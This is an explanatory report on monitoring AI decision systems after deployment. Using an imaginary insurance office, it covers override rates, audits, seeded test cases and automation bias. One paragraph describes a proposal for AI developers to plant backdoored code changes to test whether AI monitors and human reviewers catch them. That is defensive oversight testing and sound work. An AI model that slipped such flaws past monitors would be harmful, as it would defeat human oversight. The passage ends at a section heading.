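# Keeping trust in AI decision systems accurate after deployment: override rates, incident counts and periodic review

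## What it means to keep trust accurate after deployment

An AI decision system recommends or makes decisions on individual cases, such as insurance claims, loan applications, medical scans or security alerts. Before putting one into service, an organisation tests it, usually on past cases, and decides how much staff may rely on it. That decision can become wrong within months, even if nobody has made a mistake, because different cases come in, the supplier replaces the software, or staff change their habits. Keeping trust accurate after deployment means continuing to measure how reliable the system is, comparing that with how much people rely on it, and acting when the two no longer match.

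Plans for this work seem to be rare, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment. When clinicians do check a tool, they commonly look at its average performance, occasionally and by hand, and patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline.

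The example throughout this report is an imaginary insurance office that handles 10,000 claims a quarter. An AI system recommends "pay" or "reject" for each claim, and staff see the recommendation and make the final decision.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. At the office, reliance is whether an assessor accepts, checks or rejects a recommendation. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and self-confidence. The office can log only the behaviour, so its records don't show whether an assessor accepted a recommendation because they agreed with it or because they had forty files waiting.

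Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Because logs don't show people's attitudes, an organisation checks calibration in practice by comparing how much people rely on the system with how reliable it is for each kind of case.

Trust should be accurate for each kind of case because a system can perform better on some kinds than on others. Suppose a claims assessor accepts nearly all of a system's decisions on both motor and storm claims, although the system is much weaker on storm claims. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity, because the assessor's trust doesn't reflect the difference in performance. An assessor who still relies on an impression formed in the launch month has low temporal specificity, which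 monitoring after deployment is meant to correct.

The usual terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. If 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, an alarm that goes off for 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones will go off 585 times, and 495 of those claims will be honest. Staff who learn to dismiss the alarm are reacting sensibly to most of what they see, but they will also dismiss the 90 fraudulent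 claims it flags.

Misuse often stems from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation. In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. Whether a given habit of reliance helps or harms therefore depends on how accurate the system's advice is, which can change after launch.

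The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion: people reject a machine's recommendations even when these are better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, with the true result after each one. Others made their own forecasts and saw the results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The first study required a single choice covering ten forecasts, which is quite different from an experienced assessor overruling one recommendation. The result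 is still directly relevant after launch, because that is when staff start to see the system's mistakes regularly.

Permission, the third element alongside reliability and reliance, is what the organisation lets the system do with a kind of case: advise, decide subject to review, or decide alone. Each of the three can change while the others stay the same. The system may get worse at storm claims while staff accept its recommendations as often as before. Staff may lose faith after one embarrassing error although the system is as good as ever. Or the system may improve on windscreen claims, and staff may rightly accept nearly all its recommendations, while an old rule still requires them to open every file. An organisation can also give a system more permission than the evidence supports. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating functions without due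 regard for the effect on human performance, and they warn that it can lead to misuse and disuse.

Accurate trust does not guarantee better decisions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes conflicting results and cites an explanation that calibration makes no difference when a person and a system perform well and badly on the same cases. An assessor who would have made the same mistake as the system gains little from knowing when to doubt it. People can even be right to rely on a system that performs worse than they do, if this frees their attention for something more important.

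### How a sound judgement goes out of date

A case has features *x* (the form, the photographs, the policy) and a right answer *y*. The probability of seeing a particular *x* and *y* together is p(*x*, *y*) = p(*y* | *x*) p(*x*), and either factor can change.

Data drift is a change in the incoming cases. In its pure form, which Dolin and colleagues call covariate shift, the distribution of cases, p(*x*), changes while the right answer for any given case stays the same. Suppose the office's system is right on 98% of motor claims and 85% of storm claims. In a quarter with 9,000 motor claims and 1,000 storm claims, it is right 96.7% of the time. If a stormy winter then brings 6,000 motor claims and 4,000 storm claims, the figure drops to 92.8%, even though the system's accuracy on each type of claim is unchanged. Conversely, Dolin and colleagues warn that an average may mask a decline in one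 subgroup of patients.

With concept drift, p(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same case now has a different right answer. For example, if a court strikes down a standard insurance exclusion for damp damage, the claims that arrive the next morning look just like last week's, but rejecting them under that exclusion is no longer correct. A new clinical guideline can have the same effect in medicine.

Dolin and colleagues also distinguish label shift, in which the proportions of the right answers change but cases with a given answer look the same as before. Their example is the seasonal rise and fall of flu. At the office, it might be a year in which fraud doubles. Fraudulent claims look the same, but there are more of them, so a borderline claim is more likely to be fraudulent than an identical claim the year before.

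When a vendor updates an AI system, the organisation is no longer using the version it tested. If the new version reads scanned repair invoices differently, for example, last year's test results no longer show how well the system works.

A new failure mode is a type of error that nobody had seen at launch. For example, claimants might start to send AI-generated images of damage, and the system recommends "pay". Such errors can be hard to spot from the outside. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system may not "fail safely" when it meets an unfamiliar input, and may instead make a confident, wrong prediction that a busy clinician does not question.

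That clinician is understandably part of the problem. The same article describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. An assessor at the office opens every file in the first month. Six months later, after hundreds of recommendations that turned out fine, the assessor opens only the large ones. Even if the system has not changed, the assessor may now accept a recommendation without looking at the file, so an acceptance no longer reliably means that someone checked and agreed.

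### A routine for teams, and what practitioners lack

In *When Should Your Team Override AI?*, management researchers Atanassova, Khan and Khan (2026) propose a five-stage "trust calibration routine": co-sensing, co-framing, co-deciding, action and feedback, and trust reconfiguration. The routine targets both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which they argue make decisions worse. Its core indicators are the override rate (the proportion of AI recommendations that a team reverses) and override accuracy (how often those reversals are correct). They apply the five stages, with different emphases, to two worked examples, a credit-scoring system and a customer-service assistant with a humanlike manner.

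The proposed routine combines earlier research on organisations, information systems and human factors. The worked examples illustrate the routine but do not test it. Ending with "trust reconfiguration" still seems right, because measuring reliance achieves little if nobody adjusts it afterwards. However, a wrong recommendation that everybody accepted would not show up in override rates or incident counts.

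*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey of the field from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that the centre held in 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from industry and universities. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column below adds what each might mean at the insurance office.

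| Category | Question | At the insurance office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of right recommendations on storm claims |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Hours of downtime in a month |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether assessors can follow the reasons on the screen |
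| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Forged documents that exploit a weakness |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether rejection letters meet the legal rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse over the years |

Trust calibration involves both functionality and human factors, because it compares a measurement from each. The practitioners had many complaints about both. They wanted performance baselines, and thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. They lacked good sets of cases with known right answers. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and others struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before switching them on. Some did not know what the plan was after someone found an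 anomaly, so even a successful alarm might not lead to any action.

Participants also thought that too little attention goes to the feedback loop between a system and its users. One asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning how users change their behaviour because they use the system, which is close to what happens to the assessor who stops opening files. Another participant wanted more thought about what telemetry, the usage data that systems send back, can reveal about patterns of use. Asking users directly is difficult because people ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones answer.

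These findings come from notes taken at workshops, mostly with generative AI in mind, so they show what practitioners find hard but give little indication of how many of them do. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published literature. Rao and colleagues read this, together with the wide range of difficulties people raised, as a possible sign that research has neglected the subject.

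### The order of work

An assessor who overrules a recommendation corrects one claim. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, people study many decisions together, often over days or weeks, to change the system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. Keeping trust accurate is mainly systemic work, though it relies on records from real-time oversight.

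The insurance office works to keep trust accurate in seven steps. Staff log every recommendation and what they did with it. Someone carefully checks a sample of the decisions to learn which were right. The office then uses those results to interpret the override figures, which can't be read properly without them. Between reviews, it tries to detect change early from shifts in the data, incidents and near misses. When results change, analysts attribute this to the mix of claims, the system, the people or the process. Managers consider these findings in a periodic review, then change what the system may decide or how closely staff check it, or leave both alone.

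An override rate that falls from 8% to 4% could mean that the system has improved or that the assessors have stopped checking its decisions. The office can't tell which until somebody reviews the accepted claims.

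## Recording decisions and finding out which were right

For the insurance office, logging recommendations and decisions is mostly careful bookkeeping. Finding out which decisions were right is harder, because a claimant whose valid claim the office rejected may give up, and one who got away with fraud won't report it.

### What to log

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) builds a set of measures from six items per decision: the person's initial decision, the AI's prediction, the person's final decision, their reported confidence, the time of each step, and the right answer. An office that wants to explain changes later also needs to record the type of case, the system version and the reason for any override.

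| Field | Example | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Case type | Storm damage | Separate figures for each kind of claim, and a correction when the mix changes |
| System version | The vendor's release number and the office's own settings | A comparison of results before and after an update |
| Recommendation and stated confidence | "Reject", 80% | A check on whether recommendations with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time |
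| Assessor's own view before seeing the recommendation | "Pay" | Separating errors that the system caused from errors the assessor would have made anyway |
| Final decision | "Reject" | The override rate |
| Reason code | "Photo shows older damage" | Finding out what the system repeatedly gets wrong |
| Time spent | 40 seconds | Spotting acceptances that nobody checked |
| Later outcome, with its date and source | Appeal upheld on 12 March | Working out which decisions were right |

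The office should save each recommendation as the assessor saw it. If an analyst instead runs last spring's claims through the current version of the system, some recommendations will differ, and the analyst will count overrides that never happened.

The assessor's first view is the field that takes the most work to collect, because the assessor has to decide the claim twice. Suppose an assessor first writes "pay", then sees that the AI recommends "reject" and rejects the claim, and an audit later finds that "pay" was right. Lee calls this "changed-to-wrong". Without the first view, the log would show only that the assessor accepted a wrong recommendation, and nobody could tell whether the assessor would have wrongly rejected the claim without the AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends the same record of first decision, AI result and final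 decision, so that hospitals can count harmful changes as well as helpful ones.

First views also show whether people's unaided judgement is getting worse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort might explain part of the fall. A hospital would notice such a fall only if it measured unaided performance.

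The office could ask assessors to record their own view of a random 5% of claims before they see the system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests this practice partly because writing down an answer makes people think about the file. Its report on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), notes that seeing the system's output only after making a judgement can reduce automation bias. Assessors will therefore probably catch more errors on the 5% than on the other claims, so the office should not assume that the results represent the rest.

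Time spent on a file is a noisy measure of review, since a file can be open while nobody is reading it. It still helps identify reviews that were too short, such as when an assessor accepts a recommendation on a forty-page file in six seconds. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, had staff who were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS report, many of them processed notices without a proper review because targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and a log with only a "reviewed" box would still have recorded human oversight of those notices.

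The outcome field needs more than "right" or "wrong". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for companies that use AI in their own AI research, suggests recording how serious each defect was and whether it was found during review, after review, or only once the work was in use. It also suggests recording how much AI helped with the human review. This matters at the office too, because if assessors ask a chatbot to summarise long files, their second opinions depend partly on AI.

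### Overrides that never reach the log

An override consists of two events, which may be recorded in different software. For example, the system recommends rejecting a claim on Monday, and an assessor pays it on Thursday. To find the override, someone has to link the payment to the earlier recommendation and see that they conflict.

The join between recommendations and decisions can fail when a claim's number or recommendation changes. The office may split a claim into buildings and contents and give each part a new number. Monday's recommendation may also change to "pay" on Tuesday, when a repair invoice arrives and the system runs again. A payment on Thursday then matches Tuesday's recommendation but not Monday's. The sensible rule is to compare the decision with the last recommendation the assessor saw before making it, and to keep the earlier ones on file.

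Some overrides are logged as acceptances. An assessor who thinks the system is wrong about a leak can change the leak's description from "gradual" to "sudden". The system then recommends "pay" and the assessor accepts. The office can catch this only if it also logs changes that staff make to a claim after the first recommendation.

The simplest remedy is for the decision screen to save the recommendation, the system version and the assessor's choice in one record when the assessor decides. Somebody should still check fifty payments and rejections from the payment system against these records each month.

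Reason codes fail gradually. An assessor with a growing queue is likely to choose "other" rather than scroll through 25 codes to close a claim. If nobody asks about those choices, "other" may be the most common code within a year. A list of about six codes, taken from what assessors wrote in their own words during the first month, is more likely to work. The office can require a line of text with "other", have an analyst read a batch of those lines each quarter, and add a code when the same explanation keeps turning up.

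If only overrides require a reason, accepting the recommendation becomes the quickest way to finish a file. Also asking for a reason on a few randomly chosen acceptances reduces that incentive.

Staff may also distort the record on purpose. Vuori, Burkhard and Pitkäranta (2026), in *It's Amazing*, followed a company as it introduced and used a new AI tool. They distinguished cognitive trust, roughly whether people think the system is competent, from emotional trust, whether they feel comfortable with it. Depending on how the two combined, some people added detail to their digital footprints, while others manipulated, restricted or withdrew their data. The AI then worked from skewed data and performed worse, which eroded trust further and stalled adoption.

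That qualitative study looked at one company and the data fed to its AI, so applying it to an override log is an inference, though a fairly natural one. An assessor who believes managers will use the log to rank staff has a reason to avoid overrides, or to choose whichever code sounds most defensible. Vendors may also train later versions of the system on the office's decisions, which would carry the distortion into those versions.

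Managers can also distort the override rate. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but according to the EDPS report, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in those offices would have reflected the managers' instructions. Keeping the log out of individual appraisals would help, but that is hard to promise when an office also wants to find assessors who need more training.

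### Where right answers come from

Even a perfect log shows only who disagreed with whom. The office has five main ways to learn who was right.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed outcomes | Low, once linked to the log | Months or years | Often missing for one of the two decisions |
| Random audit sample | High, because an expert decides each case again | Days or weeks | The auditors' own mistakes |
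| Blind second review | Slightly higher, because someone must hide the earlier decision | Days or weeks | Mistakes that auditors and assessors share |
| Seeded cases | Moderate, because someone must build and remove them | None, as the answer is known in advance | Covers only the errors that someone thought to plant |
| Appeals | Low, because the office handles them anyway | Weeks or months | Comes only from people who lost and chose to complain |

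Outcomes are the best evidence of whether some decisions were right, but the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and loans are the standard example.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. The system recommends lending to 700 people and refusing 300, and the loan officers follow it every time. Of the 700 borrowers, 35 default, so 95% of the "lend" recommendations were right. Nobody knows how many of the "refuse" recommendations were right, because a refused applicant never gets a chance to repay. The system was right on 93.5% of all applications if 30 of the 300 would have repaid, but on only 76.5% if 200 would have, and the lender's records would be the same either way.

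Overrides have the same gap. When an officer lends despite a "refuse" recommendation, the lender eventually learns from repayment data whether the officer was right, but it never learns this when an officer refuses someone the system would have accepted. The applicants who received loans through overrides also don't represent refused applicants in general, since officers presumably chose the most promising.

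A lender can estimate how many of its refusals were mistaken by lending to a small random share of the people it would have refused. If it lends to 30 of the 300 and 18 repay, perhaps 60% of the refusals were mistaken, and the lender has made 12 bad loans to find out. At the insurance office, paying a random selection of rejected claims would cost money without showing which were justified, so someone has to investigate them.

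Appeals provide even less of the missing information about which decisions were right. People with strong cases, spare time or a lawyer are more likely to appeal, so if 60 of 1,500 rejected claimants appeal and 30 win, the office can't conclude that half of all the rejections were wrong. Appeals also miss claims that were wrongly approved, because claimants don't appeal against being paid. Successful appeals are good for discovering a type of error that the office had not thought of, but poor for estimating how common it is.

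When correct answers arrive late or are expensive to get, Lee suggests sampling, or using substitutes such as how often people and the system disagree. Disagreement isn't much help here because the office is trying to find out what its disagreement with the system means, so sampling is the remaining option.

### Drawing and reviewing the sample

The audit must include claims that nobody had any reason to doubt. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows why in a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where AI flags possible payment errors for people to review but cannot detect some types of error. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. An office that audits only flagged,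 contested or low-confidence claims would similarly miss errors in the rest.

A random sample matters most when the system decides alone. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider letting AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which is currently illegal in the UK. Hospitals usually check quality through discrepancy audits, which compare reports with each other and so can't be done without a human report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. They doubt that adverse event reports would be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

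The EDPS report identifies two limits of sampling: reviewers usually see a decision after it has taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, and heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Heavier sampling is fine as long as the analyst later weights each audited case to account for it.

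The auditor should see neither the system's recommendation nor the assessor's decision. The EDPS report distinguishes a sequential second review, in which one person checks another's decision, from a parallel one, in which two people judge the case without knowing each other's answer. The parallel version avoids bias from the first judgement. To audit this way, the office would remove the recommendation and the assessor's notes from each file and mix overridden and accepted claims together, so that the auditor can't guess which are which.

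The office also has to decide whether auditors may see evidence that arrived after the decision, such as a plumber's report. An auditor who reads it may find an error that nobody could have avoided at the time. Such errors should count when the office measures how often decisions turn out wrong, but it is unfair to hold them against an assessor. Either rule is workable, provided the office uses the same one every quarter.

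### The audit, worked through

In one quarter, the office's assessors overrode 1,200 of the system's 10,000 recommendations and accepted the other 8,800. Auditors randomly selected 300 overridden claims and 400 accepted ones and decided them again.

| | Claims in the quarter | Audited | System wrong in the audit | Scaled up to the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 1,200 | 300 | 175 | 700 errors caught |
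| Accepted | 8,800 | 400 | 14 | 308 errors missed |

Since the only choices are "pay" and "reject", an assessor who rightly reverses a recommendation has caught an error by the system. The assessors were right in 175 of the 300 audited overrides, or 58.3%, which is their override accuracy. Applied to all 1,200 overrides, that makes 700 caught errors. Among the audited acceptances, 14 of 400 were wrong, a missed-error share of 3.5%. Applied to 8,800, that makes 308 missed errors. The system was therefore wrong on about 1,008 claims, or 10%, and the catch rate is

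700 ÷ (700 + 308) = 69%.

Scaling is essential because the auditors checked a quarter of the overrides but fewer than one in twenty acceptances. Each audited override stands for 4 claims and each audited acceptance for 22. Pooling the two samples without scaling would give 175 caught errors out of 189, an inflated catch rate of 93%.

How sure can the office be of the 69%? Most of the uncertainty comes from the number 14. Finding 14 errors in 400 claims is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share anywhere between about 1.9% and 5.8%. Across 8,800 acceptances, that is between 170 and 510 missed errors. With 170 the catch rate would be 80%, and with 510 it would be 58%. The uncertainty about the 700 barely adds to this. So the honest answer is "roughly 58% to 80%", which is wide for an audit of 700 claims. Auditing 100 overrides and 600 acceptances would have taken about the same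 effort and narrowed the range slightly, to about 60% to 79%. (How large an audit must be to detect a change is a separate calculation, which comes later.)

An audit of overrides alone can't produce the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that assessors caught, because it doesn't count errors in the claims they accepted. Auditing only overrides is tempting because there are fewer of them, somebody has already disagreed about them, and more than half turn out to contain a system error. Suppose the auditors review all 1,200 overrides and establish beyond doubt that 700 were right. If the accepted claims contain no errors, the assessors caught 100% of the system's mistakes. If 10% of the accepted claims are wrong, they caught 44%. The override files can't rule out even the absurd case in which every accepted claim is wrong and the assessors caught only 7%.

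### When auditors make the same mistakes

A serious objection is that the auditors may share the assessors' mistakes. The auditors are probably former assessors. They trained on the same manual and work in the same building, so where the manual is wrong about an exclusion, assessor and auditor will make the same error. Gan and Gan give a similar example, in which a human reviewer and a second AI model rely on the same incorrect reference material.

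The objection is sound, and the errors it describes make the catch rate too high. A missed error goes uncounted if the assessor and auditor both wrongly agree with the system, and a bad override counts as a caught error if they both wrongly disagree with it. If the auditors recognise only half of the errors that the assessors missed, the true number of missed errors is 616, and the catch rate is 53% instead of 69%.

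Ordinary carelessness by auditors can have the opposite effect and make the catch rate look too low. If they wrongly reject 2% of the correct acceptances, about 8 of the 14 "errors" are not errors. The remaining 6 would scale up to 132 missed errors and a catch rate of 84%. A second auditor should therefore check every accepted claim that the first one calls wrong. This removes the false errors but doesn't correct for shared blind spots, because the second auditor sees only claims already called wrong.

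Using reviewers who differ from one another helps with those. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because each caught some that others missed. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. These were AI reviewers, so the result doesn't show what people would miss, and Litvak did not count false alarms. Still, insurance auditors might have the same weakness, noticing a forged invoice but not that a page about an earlier claim on the same roof is missing.

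The office could borrow auditors from another insurer, or compare its verdicts with court rulings and ombudsman decisions where those exist. It could also use cases whose answers it already knows, so that no auditor has to judge them.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test with a known answer, placed unannounced among real work. An analyst could take a closed claim whose answer is beyond dispute, change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation and put it in an assessor's queue. The analyst already knows the recommendation is wrong, so nobody has to judge that afterwards.

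*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains the appeal of testing how well overseers perform. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and there are two ways to check compliance. One is to use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. The other is to watch overseers at work and see whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. The checklist is much cheaper, but an office could tick every item and still have assessors who miss most errors.

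Airports already test security officers this way with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of real luggage. Officers get immediate feedback, and at many airports those who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, then asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the doctored images.

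The screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. In some, the fake item seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would have put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Since unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They trust it more for comparing screeners, because those who do well on fake threats also do better in a separate certification test.

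Seeding errors can also improve the performance it is meant to measure, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports insert fake threats partly for this reason. The effect hardly matters across all the office's claims, where the system is wrong one time in ten. But for a kind of claim where it is wrong one time in 500, a few seeded errors a week could make assessors noticeably more alert.

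Several recent experiments have planted errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, in which doctors worked through invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the trial involved 44 doctors and six cases, and all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

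An office that seeds errors only in the launch month, while everybody is still suspicious of the system, will miss the mistakes people make once they trust it. In an older mammogram experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists first read ten images with suggestions that were always correct, so that they came to see the supposed AI as credible. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers got 82.3% of images right when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

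*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a catch rate for seeded cases depends on the size of the planted errors. The experts also changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%), which suggests that people can notice an error without acting on it. The office should count the final decision, since that is what the claimant receives.

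Seeded cases can also help explain why people let errors stand. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They independently varied whether the score was labelled as a person's or an AI's and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The office could copy this design by showing the same wrong "reject" to some assessors as the system's recommendation and to others as a colleague's.

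Test designers need to include right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Gan and Gan point out that someone who rejects everything would otherwise appear to detect errors perfectly. Their measure, which comes from signal detection theory, combines the two kinds of result:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong recommendations reversed) − *z*(share of right recommendations reversed),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The audit above supplies both shares. Assessors reversed 69% of the wrong recommendations. They also reversed 500 of the 8,992 right ones, a wrongful override rate of 5.6%. That gives *d′* = 0.51 + 1.59 = 2.1. Now imagine assessors with exactly the same ability who became more suspicious, and reversed 20% of the right recommendations. Their catch rate would rise to about 90%, although they would be no better at telling good recommendations from bad.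 They would also make about 1,800 wrongful overrides a quarter instead of 500.

Seeding gives a fairly precise estimate from few cases. If assessors catch 69 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 78%, which is narrower than the interval from the audit of 700 claims. All 100 seeded cases are errors, whereas the auditors had to read 400 accepted claims to find 14. But, as Gan and Gan stress, the result applies only to the kinds of error that somebody planted. If analysts seed forged invoices and the system's real mistakes concern damp, the office will learn how often assessors catch forged invoices but not how often they catch the system's real mistakes. The audit measures real errors, though less precisely, and the 14 it found are a good guide to what to seed next.

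Organisations with several layers of checking can plant errors before the first layer and see which ones get through them all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for AI developers, whose AI agents write code that other AI systems monitor before people see any of it. The developer would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that both the monitors and the staff missed. According to the paper, nobody has yet run such a test on the human reviewers behind the monitors, or at least nobody has made one public.

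Anyone who plants an error also has to be able to remove it. The office's software should intercept a seeded claim after the assessor decides and before any money or letter goes out. It should also mark the claim in the log, so that analysts can leave it out of the quarter's figures and the vendor doesn't train the next version on it.

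## What an override rate can and cannot tell you

The override rate is the easiest figure for the insurance office to get, because the office can calculate it from the log alone. But an override counts the same whether the assessor corrected a wrong rejection of a valid claim or replaced a sound recommendation with a bad decision.

### The arithmetic

When a decision has only two possible answers, three quantities determine all the others: the system's error rate, *e*; the share of its wrong recommendations that reviewers override, *h*; and the share of its right recommendations that they override, *f*.

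Caught errors then make up a share *eh* of all claims, and wrongful overrides a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Together they give

override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

override accuracy = *eh* ÷ override rate.

A claimant gets a wrong decision if the system is wrong and nobody reverses it, or if the system is right and somebody does:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Overriding a correct decision raises both the override rate and the final error rate, so a higher override rate can mean better or worse decisions. The share of accepted claims that were decided wrongly is *e*(1 − *h*) divided by (1 − override rate), where *e* is the system's error rate and *h* is the share of its errors that reviewers override.

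Now compare two quarters of 10,000 claims each. The launch quarter uses rounded versions of the audit results above.

| | Launch quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Wrong recommendations reversed | 700 | 800 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 500 | 400 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Override accuracy | 58% | 67% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 50% |
| Missed-error share | 3.4% | 9.1% |
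| Wrong final decisions | 800 | 1,200 |

The number of wrong decisions rises by half here, but a manager who saw only the override rate would think nothing had changed, and one who also saw override accuracy would think the assessors had got better. Atanassova and colleagues name these two figures as core indicators of calibrated trust.

The reason is that each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so

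final error rate = *e* − override rate × (2 × override accuracy − 1).

At launch, the assessors' overrides removed 700 errors and added 500, a net reduction of 200. In the later quarter the net reduction doubled to 400. But the number of errors before review had risen from 1,000 to 1,600, so the number left afterwards rose from 800 to 1,200. The override rate and override accuracy show the net reduction but not how many errors there were to begin with, because the errors that assessors didn't override are among the accepted claims.

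Override accuracy also tends to rise when a system gets worse, since there are more errors for an override to hit. If the assessors had kept their launch habits exactly (the same *h* and *f*), their override accuracy would have risen to 71% and the override rate to 16%. Instead they reversed a smaller share of both wrong and right recommendations, which happened to bring the rate back to 12%. (Dividing the extra errors between the system and the assessors takes a separate calculation, described later.)

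An audit of 400 accepted claims from each quarter would detect the decline. It would find about 14 errors in the launch quarter and 36 in the later one. The 95% ranges for the missed-error share are roughly 2% to 6% and 6% to 12%, which barely touch.

The missed-error share also ignores wrongful overrides. Suppose suspicious assessors catch the same 700 errors as at launch but also reverse 1,800 correct recommendations. The missed-error share is only 4%, yet 2,100 final decisions are wrong. Override accuracy, now 28%, would reveal the problem. The office therefore needs the override rate, override accuracy and the missed-error share together, from which it can calculate everything in the table.

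All of this assumes that each decision has only two possible answers. If the system recommends paying £2,000 and an assessor changes it to £5,000 when the right amount is £3,000, the assessor has replaced one wrong amount with another. An office that sets amounts has to count such overrides separately.

### High, low, rising and falling rates

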